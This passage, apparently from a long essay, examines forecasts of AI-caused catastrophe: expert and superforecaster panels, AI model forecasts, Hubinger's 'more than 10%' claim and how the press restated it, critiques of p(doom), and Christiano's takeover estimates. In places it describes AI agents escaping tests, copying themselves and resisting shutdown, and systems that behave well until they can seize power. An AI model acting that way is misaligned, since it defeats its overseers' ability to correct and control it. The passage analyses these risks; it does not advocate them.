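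The panel also forecast the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median probability by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such a disaster happens, both experts and superforecasters saw a one in four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

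In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than the experts did, but here they think a harm event is slightly more likely than the experts do. Their answers to Carlsmith's premises followed the same pattern.

Some of the panel's other answers support the idea that governments would act. The median expert and the median superforecaster both saw a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts think such a restriction is about three times as likely as a harm event over nearly the same period, so they don't expect governments to wait for 50 deaths. But restricting one release is a much smaller step than controlling a dangerous technology, and we can infer little from the panel's answers about whether governments would go that far.

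### Why most of the risk comes after 2030

The median expert's 5% for 2100 is about 17 times the 0.3% for 2030, mostly because the period is longer. When the panel answered, about four and a half years remained until the end of 2030, and nearly 75 until the end of 2100. If the annual risk stayed at its average for the first period, the total risk would reach 4.8% by 2100.

The average annual risk in each period depends on how fast AI is assumed to progress:

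| Assumption about AI progress | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| None | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Rapid | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

If progress is slow, the annual risk more than doubles after 2030. If progress is rapid, the risk starts high and halves after 2050. Both patterns fit the arrival model. The annual risk in the middle row looks almost constant because experts don't know how fast progress will be, and averaging over early and late arrivals spreads the risk over time.

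In the eighth set of questions, from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Combining the experts' figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A question about 2030 therefore leaves out most of the period in which the median expert expects AGI to arrive, and 94% of the risk of an AI catastrophe this century.

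These dates depend on a demanding definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Falling short in a single occupation would disqualify it, so a system that was brilliant at hacking and biology but poor at teaching could be very dangerous without counting as AGI.

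The date also refers to when panellists agree that AGI has arrived, which could be years after it does. The institute has misreported a forecast of the panel's opinions before. Experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality, but the institute originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. It corrected the wording after readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability.

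Experts may also be underestimating how fast AI will improve. METR's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, which already covered more than four-fifths of the expected increase.

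Going by the medians, an expert who became certain of rapid progress by 2030 would raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 5% to 10%. This doubling would still leave most of their disagreement with people who think AI will probably kill everyone. The median expert expects humanity to avoid such a catastrophe even if AI surpasses people at nearly everything within five years.

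### Four AI systems forecast the danger from AI

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute started asking AI systems similar questions. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by four leading language models. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The process repeats every week, and the dashboard shows the median of the four answers.

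On 10 September the models forecast a 0.01% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI within 12 months and a 0.47% chance by 2030. Their forecasts for later dates were roughly two to three times as high as the expert panel's.

| Global catastrophe | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, expert panel | 2% | 5% |
| Caused by AI, AIRO models | 6% | 12.3% |
| Any cause, expert panel | 4.2% | 10% |
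| Any cause, AIRO models | 8.5% | 19% |

The four models' median forecast for AI catastrophes by 2050 was 6% when the dashboard launched. Opus 5 gave the lowest figure, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%. Since the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, the other two models must both have given between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's figure is well below the other three and close to the human experts'. Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times on 23 September, put the models' figure at less than 5%. The dashboard changes weekly, so the figure may have changed after the launch.

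There is some reason to take the models' forecasts seriously. The institute tests them on ForecastBench, which, according to Epoch AI, takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others automatically from databases. Nobody knows the answers at the time of the forecasts, so the models can't have learned them in training. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on the institute's questions by July 2026, and that one won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, that September.

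But these successes were on questions that people could check fairly soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based partly on conversations with people at the institute, explains that nobody knows whether the models are any good at long-range forecasts. They also did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. AIRO's forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when it was conditional on AI improving faster over the next six months than each model had forecast. An increase is plausible, but the exact factor is less certain because AI systems have done badly on conditional questions.

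Forecasts about AI are a particular weakness. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. Some experts reply that this could be one mistake rather than many, because AI's abilities tend to rise together, so a forecaster who is wrong about mathematics will probably be wrong about programming too. The institute's staff also said that telling a model to assume rapid progress doesn't fix the problem, because the model raises all its AI-related estimates without really working out what rapid progress would lead to.

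### How much small disasters reveal about large ones

AIRO also covers smaller losses, and Harford describes a scale that runs from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. He thinks we might well learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones, since we can observe small losses. We can also use them to test the forecasts. If disasters that kill a thousand people turn out to be five times as common as the models predicted, we should trust the models' forecasts of bigger disasters less.

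AIRO counts illness and economic damage as well as deaths. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage, which works out at $2.2 million per death. A year of expensive computer failures could therefore reach the same threshold as an event that kills 100,000 people.

Counting economic damage as well as deaths can greatly raise the estimated probability of an AI disaster. *Probability of AI Caused Disaster*, a post on LessWrong, describes a prediction market that gave a 32% chance that an AI disaster would kill a million people or do $100 billion of damage before 2030. Another market gave a lower probability for a disaster that kills 100,000 people, even though that is a tenth as many deaths. The post attributes the difference to the first market's inclusion of economic damage and deliberate misuse.

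In MIT's recent survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions. With reasonable, affordable precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell to five. These results can't be compared directly with LEAP's 0.3%, because a catastrophe in this survey could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or a comparable harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The 18 figures are means, not medians. As GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains, the types of risk overlap, so their probabilities should not be added together.

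Extrapolating from smaller disasters to a catastrophe would be hard even if the forecasts counted only deaths. Many kinds of disaster follow a power law, in which events become rarer in a regular way as they get larger. Suppose a disaster a hundred times as deadly is ten times as rare. LEAP's 62% forecast for the harm event corresponds to an average of about one such event by 2050, if they occur at random. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as deadly as one that kills 50 people, so it would be about 4,000 times as rare, with a 0.02% chance of happening by 2050. If a disaster had to be a thousand times as deadly to be ten times as rare, the chance would be 0.4%. Both estimates are probably too high, because many harm events would cost money without killing anyone.

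The median expert gave 2%, five times the higher answer and more than 80 times the lower one. So experts probably expect an AI catastrophe to happen in a different way from ordinary accidents, rather than as an unusually bad one. If so, we can't learn much about it from a record of ordinary accidents.

Small events provide evidence about large ones when they share causes. Suppose AI agents repeatedly escape from tests, copy themselves to other computers and resist being shut down, as some incidents in 2026 partly foreshadowed. Each incident might do only a few million dollars of damage, but an AI takeover would require the same failures, in which developers don't know what a system is trying to do and can't contain it. Researchers could use the incidents to measure how often safeguards fail and how quickly people regain control. If the incidents became more frequent and harder to stop as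 systems improved, that would be a good reason to raise estimates of the larger risk.

Losses from online fraud tell us almost nothing about the chance of extinction. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025, and LEAP's median expert forecast for 2031 is $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many panellists expected AI-generated voices, videos and personalised messages to be a main cause. The extra $24 billion under rapid progress could move the world up AIRO's ladder, but fraudsters need living victims with money, so even much larger losses would not turn into extinction. Growth in fraud could still be weak evidence about AI's ability to persuade people, which might be useful to a power-seeking system.

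Errors in infrastructure could stay local or affect many places. If one city's power company installs a faulty model and 60 people die, the fault would have no natural way to spread. But if the same model controls hundreds of power grids, one flaw could bring them all down at once, and the first blackout would be a useful warning about the rest.

A lack of small disasters can also be misleading. Carlsmith worried about systems that behave well until they can seize power. Such a system would cause no smaller losses beforehand, so its record would look the same as a safe system's. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones the Lucretius problem. They recommend inventing and refining detailed scenarios of disasters that haven't happened, because analysts can't give a probability to something they haven't thought of.

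*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, objects that no validated method supports probabilities of extinction from AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote it, advises LEAP and thinks it is extremely valuable, so he doesn't object to forecasting in general. AIRO's ladder answers the objection only in part. After a few years we'll know how well the models predict losses of a billion dollars, but good forecasts of fraud wouldn't validate their forecasts of extinction. AIRO's separate forecasts for misalignment, cyberattacks and epidemics should be more useful than a single total for judging the extinction forecasts, because they at least divide the small losses by cause.

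## The claim of September 2026: more than 10 per cent within a decade

On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote on X that he thought AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned a few hours earlier with his own warning. News reports soon conflated the two statements, and critics attacked the practice of giving such numbers. Two days after Hubinger's post, the AIRO models put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.47%.

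### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns its basic abilities. In the thread announcing his resignation, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that some who sounded sensible in the press were privately afraid. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that the post drew more than 125 million views. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested.

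His sentence about the end of the decade is a claim about what other people believe, and it contains no probability. The word "could" makes the claim weak, since someone who puts the chance at 1% can sincerely say that AI could kill everyone. Checking it would require asking the staff of the leading AI companies, whom the AI Impacts surveys probably underrepresent.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and gave a number: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* quotes his post in full. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. He also described the risk from existing models as "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. Financial Express' *‘AI could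 kill all humans’* adds that the 10% is Hubinger's personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate.

The risk can be low now and still exceed 10% within ten years if nearly all the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet. In that case his figure combines the chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade with the chance that it then kills everyone by 2036. If he thinks it has an even chance of arriving, he must put the second chance above 20%, but if he is sure it will arrive, anything above 10% is enough. His post doesn't separate the two, so a reader who disagrees with the figure can't tell which judgement to dispute.

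Hubinger's figure is high even among people who study AI. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050. His estimate of more than 10% is over five times as high, for a worse outcome and a period less than half as long. If he is right, the lifetime risk is also above 10% for anyone who would otherwise live at least another ten years.

### How "the next decade" became "by 2030"

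Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036, while Coxon's ends in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts. Several journalists attached Hubinger's number to Coxon's date. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives a chance of more than 10% "this decade", but the article itself has "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's post exactly, then restates it a few lines later as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. A column in The Irish Times also gives 2030 as the forecast's end date and credits the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic, apparently Coxon.

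Moving the date to the end of 2030 makes the claim more than twice as strong. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4.4% would fall before the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would mean 2.4% a year, and 22% over the full ten years. Hubinger's figure through 2030 might be well below 4.4% if he expects superintelligence in the 2030s, or above it if he expects it in 2028. Forecasters can prevent this confusion by giving separate figures for separate periods, as Paul Christiano has done.

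The number was a senior Anthropic employee's own opinion, given in public. Attributing it to a whistleblower might lead a reader to suppose that Anthropic had calculated the risk and kept it secret.

Other reports changed the size of the claim or added a condition. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, drops the "more than" and adds that the danger applies without proper safeguards. Someone who writes ">10%" might think 12% or 40%, so 10% is the lowest reading and probably not the best one. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* applies the figure to a world without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. It also reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, puts the chance at 70% on the same condition.

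Hubinger stated no such condition, and adding one can change the estimate a lot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments or companies act, and that acting would cut the risk to 2%. The overall risk is then 6% if 10% is the risk without action, but if 10% is already the overall risk, the risk without action is 18%.

CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) keeps the "more than" but introduces an ambiguity with the word "could". Read literally, the headline gives the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, whereas Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that it will.

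### Hinton's "not unreasonable"

On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god". Harford quotes Hinton as adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A month earlier Hinton had told CNN that anybody who gives a probability like this is making "a wild guess", according to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Scribner gives Hinton's own guess as 10–20%.

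Hinton's remarks are consistent, because if nobody can make a sensible estimate, the evidence doesn't rule out 10%. But it doesn't rule out 2% or 40% either, so he gave Hubinger's number less support than Derbyshire's reaction suggests. Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates also aren't independent, because Hinton had already lowered his own to allow for his colleagues' views.

*We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that hardly anybody asked where the claims came from before accepting them, because people usually assumed that those who make the technology must know best. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes a similar complaint from inside the industry. When the head of alignment science at Anthropic gives a figure of 10%, most people without technical training take it for an expert estimate. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI,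 and no field has a record of predicting one.

### No comparable cases, tested theory or track record

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest statement of this objection before Hubinger's post, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which they republished in October 2026. They don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts, but they object to governments relying on them. They argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, and they find no such justification behind the published estimates.

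A forecaster could justify a number with past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events, though a country leaving the euro would at least resemble other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much less like any past event. People have compared it to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but in their view none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

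A tested theory could make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to rarer, larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has equations for either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the comparison shaky, and it can't be used to judge whether people could control such an AI.

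Without cases or theory, forecasters can still ask for trust because of their past successes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the best forecasters disagree wildly about AI. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The high end of the experts' range was at least 100 times the low end of the superforecasters'. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. Skill in one subject may not carry over to another, either. We wouldn't start preparing for aliens to land within a year just because someone with an excellent record on elections predicted it.

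Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, and G does the same except that G never goes below 1%. F is better, but if the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, another common measure of accuracy, each would need about a trillion.

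Those totals are so large partly because of how Narayanan and Kapoor set up the example. If F and G answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. Large exaggerations could be detected with even fewer. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If the forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. So with enough questions, a researcher could find out who exaggerates the chance of rare events in general, but nobody could check whether the same people exaggerate the chance of extinction, because it lacks comparable cases.

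Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also argue that unsure forecasters have a reason to choose the upper end of their range, since the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. This last argument isn't convincing, because someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should report about 5%, which is nearer the top of the range on a logarithmic scale but is also the fair price for a bet.

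They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they think people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. That rule doesn't help estimate the risk, though it may be a sound one for legislation. The tournament's forecasters did underestimate progress in AI.

### Reference classes for a superhuman AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tries to supply the missing comparisons. He collects several kinds of event that the arrival of a superhuman AI might resemble, works out how often each kind ends badly, and offers the results as a starting point that other arguments can raise or lower. The table gives his estimates of the chance of extinction over fifty years, except for products, where he had to count serious defects instead.

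| What superhuman AI is compared to | Lowest | Highest | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new species more intelligent than the others | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| The AI systems of today | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |

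Each row depends on choices that a reasonable person could make differently. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. If only humans count as a superintelligent newcomer, the estimate is 50%. Averaging over all eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, because as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven never wiped anything out. Averaging over all 450 or so primate species gives 0.11%.

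The estimate for inventions depends on an assumption, made before looking at the record, about how dangerous inventions are. Under Freitas-Groff's assumption, after n threatening inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). That gives 6.25% after seven inventions and 0.6% after eighty. The record is also biased, because nobody would be here to count inventions if one of them had killed everyone.

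The combined estimate depends on which average is used. Over fifty years, the ordinary weighted average is about 4%, while the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude and so gives tiny numbers much more weight, is about 0.03%. Over ten years, the period in Hubinger's claim, the two averages are 1% and 0.007%. Among the ten-year estimates of extinction itself, only those based on intelligent species exceed 10%, with a maximum of 16.5%. Using past cases to defend Hubinger's figure therefore means relying heavily on what humans did to other animals, and hardly at all on asteroids or earlier inventions.

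Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that such an AI would come to control. His estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages between 16% and 26%, far above his estimates for extinction. A p(doom) that includes permanent disempowerment should fall between his extinction and resource estimates.

Freitas-Groff's exercise only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. It shows that there are many reference classes rather than none, but they disagree by several orders of magnitude, and the method of averaging alone changes the ten-year result by a factor of about 150. He acknowledges that critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison it likes best. He replies that some comparisons are still more plausible than others, and that we can at least see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. That seems right. The exercise makes it hard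 to dismiss the risk as one in a billion, and most of his classes don't support a probability above 50%, but it can't be used to choose between 1% and 10%.

### Harford, Véliz and Gowers on what the numbers do

Tim Harford asks what a p(doom) forecast is for. Some predictions are small talk, and others win attention or build a reputation. He retells a story about a court astrologer whom Louis XI of France had decided to execute. The king first asked when the astrologer would die, and the astrologer replied that it would be three days before the king himself. The prediction was useful for keeping the astrologer alive, whether or not it was accurate.

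Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never thought seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Even with a perfect forecast, they wouldn't have known what to build. Similarly, a government can't tell from Hubinger's 10% whether to guard biology laboratories, inspect data centres or slow down the companies. Harford suspects that swapping p(doom) figures may be a way of avoiding conversations about those choices.

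The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, whose book *Prophecy* is Harford's source for the astrologer, worries that the forecasts make the danger worse. She told The Irish Times that frightened people can become paralysed, or hand more power to whoever promises safety, including the companies creating the risk. Unlike a forecast about an asteroid, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts, because it can change what people do with AI.

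Warnings could also lower estimates of the risk. Some of the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate lowered theirs because of new attention from governments and the public, which warnings presumably helped to create.

Véliz thinks the estimates differ so much because "we are clueless". The newspaper illustrates this with a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200 and the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. These figures differ partly because they cover different outcomes and dates, although people still disagree a great deal when asked the same question. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. She may well be right, but that judgement requires treating some of the numbers as better than others.

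The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He offers a way to judge the debate without a number. Arguments come in layers, starting with first thoughts, then common replies to them, then replies to those replies. He admits that until recently his own reasons for not worrying were in the first layer. Asking how many layers someone has reasoned through is a better test than asking for their percentage, because a person can copy a percentage without knowing any of the arguments.

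He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This is correct only if he means 0.1 percentage points, since cutting a 10% risk by 0.1% of its value would save about 800,000. Either way, the result depends on how much the work reduces the risk, which nobody knows how to measure. That uncertainty matters little when deciding whether to join a panel, but it would matter much more if the calculation were used to justify spending billions.

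### Pinker and Alexander on whether intelligence keeps rising

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, disputes both the high estimates and the reasoning behind them. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who fear AI build long chains of abstract reasoning from dubious assumptions. If he is right, their estimates should be low, since each doubtful assumption makes the conclusion less probable.

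Pinker admitted in an open letter to Scott Alexander in September 2026 that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. But he still thinks the stories about extinction rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. Alexander puts the chance of extinction at 20%.

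Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to people to machines. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever we call the difference, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. Pinker had doubted this sort of progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and each time the next models did what earlier ones couldn't. Alexander also cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests as different as grammar and programming. He concedes that progress must level off at some point, but says nobody has given a good reason why it should stop just short of human ability.

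To show that a vague word can still be useful, Alexander recalls a joke paper arguing that machines can never be larger than humans, because some things are long and thin while others are short and fat. Although it is hard to say whether a tall, thin person is bigger than a short, fat one, a cruise ship is bigger than both.

Alexander has the stronger case in this exchange. The past seven years went much as he expected, and Pinker admits that he underestimated the models. But the exchange is about how capable AI will become, and most of the disagreement over extinction is about what happens after that. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still gave extinction a low probability when they assumed that AGI would arrive. Pinker's point about domination matters more than his point about intelligence, because a machine could surpass people at everything without having the goal of ruling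 them. To defend a figure like 20%, Alexander has to show that the companies are likely to build systems with dangerous goals and fail to contain them.

### Decisions without a stated number

People who refuse to give a probability still have to act, and their actions imply one. Suppose a safety measure would cost Britain £10 billion and halve the chance of extinction. If the government values each of 70 million lives at £2 million, the measure is worth paying for when that chance is above about 0.014%. A minister who rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the measure would be much less effective.

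Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgement of this kind themselves when they recommend against restricting AI development and claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting at AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked for policies that also do some good if it is high. The three would probably agree on many measures, but Englander's test is fairer.

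Words without numbers can also hide a disagreement. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who recount this in their essay, say they would reserve the word for a figure about a thousand times lower, or roughly 0.015%. If Khan hadn't given a number, they might have taken her for an ally. They tell the story to show that people interpret the same number in different ways, but it shows even more clearly that people can mean very different numbers by "optimist".

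None of this makes Hubinger's 10% accurate. A decision may imply some probability without giving us reason to trust the one a particular person announces.

### Which uses survive the criticism

The estimates are most useful for deciding which dangers deserve attention. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed about the size of the risk but mostly agreed that AI should get the largest share of resources. A ranking of dangers can be right even when every probability behind it is badly wrong, as long as the errors don't change the order.

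A numerical estimate can also help readers see a forecaster's assumptions if the forecaster shows the steps behind it, as Joe Carlsmith did with his six premises. Hubinger's post is much less useful for this. He could improve it a good deal by estimating the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036 and the chance that it escapes control, and by stating what he assumes governments will do in the meantime.

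A range of estimates can guide action even if none of them is reliable. The £10 billion measure is justified at both the superforecasters' 0.38% for the century and Hubinger's 10%, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of more than 25 can support it. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01%, would reject it.

A measure that cost £10 trillion and also halved the risk would be worth paying for only if the risk were above about 14%. It would be worth it at Alexander's 20% but not at 10%. We can't tell from Freitas-Groff's comparisons or anybody's track record which of those two figures is closer to the truth, so a calculation like this can't settle whether to pay. The assumed benefit is just as doubtful as the risk. If the £10 billion measure cut the risk by a hundredth instead of a half, it would be worth buying only if the risk were above 0.7%, which is higher than the superforecasters'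 estimate.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay found a deeper problem with these sums. For an asteroid, we can estimate the risk if nobody does anything and then work out how much a mission to deflect it would help. AI has no obvious equivalent of doing nothing, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so that people will buy them. We can still rank dangers without such a baseline, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI. But to calculate how many lives a policy would save, we have to know what would have happened without it.

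## Paul Christiano's estimates for one year, three years and a lifetime

Paul Christiano has estimated the chance of an AI takeover both with and without an effort to prevent one, and has given separate figures for takeover, mass death and other permanent damage. He leads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that ChatGPT depended on. From 2024 to 2026 he led safety work at the US government's main AI agency.

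### Takeover, mass death and a damaged future in 2023

In 2023 Christiano posted a list of estimates on LessWrong because people often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome, a question that has many versions. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the list with diagrams of how the estimates relate. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

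| Outcome | Total | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that people build, 7% by smarter systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive wars or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

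The three totals overlap, so adding them would count some futures twice. The 46% chance of a damaged future includes a 20% chance that more than half of humanity dies. The other 26 percentage points cover futures in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives, but they have lost control to AI systems or made some other mistake they can't undo. Christiano's p(doom) is therefore 20% or 46%, depending on whether doom requires mass death.

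Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, which implies that half of takeovers would kill most people. One reader noticed that the 11% covers only deaths within ten years, while the 22% has no stated time limit, so the share could be higher. The difference is probably small, since Christiano told another reader that almost all his takeover risk fell within those ten years. He thought the main reason people might survive a takeover was that the AI systems might care about them a little.

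Second-hand accounts of his views vary. In *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, Al-Sibai quotes him from a 2023 podcast giving a 10–20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead, though the headline gives only the 20%. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* lists him at 10–20% without specifying an outcome. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives his estimate of an irreversibly damaged future as 55%, but Christiano's own list gives 46%.

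Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. He might answer the same question with 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% chance of takeover by AI systems that people build had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that estimate.

All these estimates took into account people's efforts to prevent a disaster. Christiano put the chance that human-built systems would take over at about 15%, or about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover. He thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80–90% likely if nobody ever made an effort. But he doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent situation, because it is hard to separate government policy from the precautions companies would take anyway.

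Christiano's timelines for powerful AI were fairly long in 2023. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, summarised them as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Patel didn't name the milestone, which was presumably AI able to transform the world. If such AI had a 22% chance of leading to a takeover soon after it arrived, whenever that was, these figures imply about a 3% chance of takeover by 2030 and 9% by 2040.

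### The September 2026 figures

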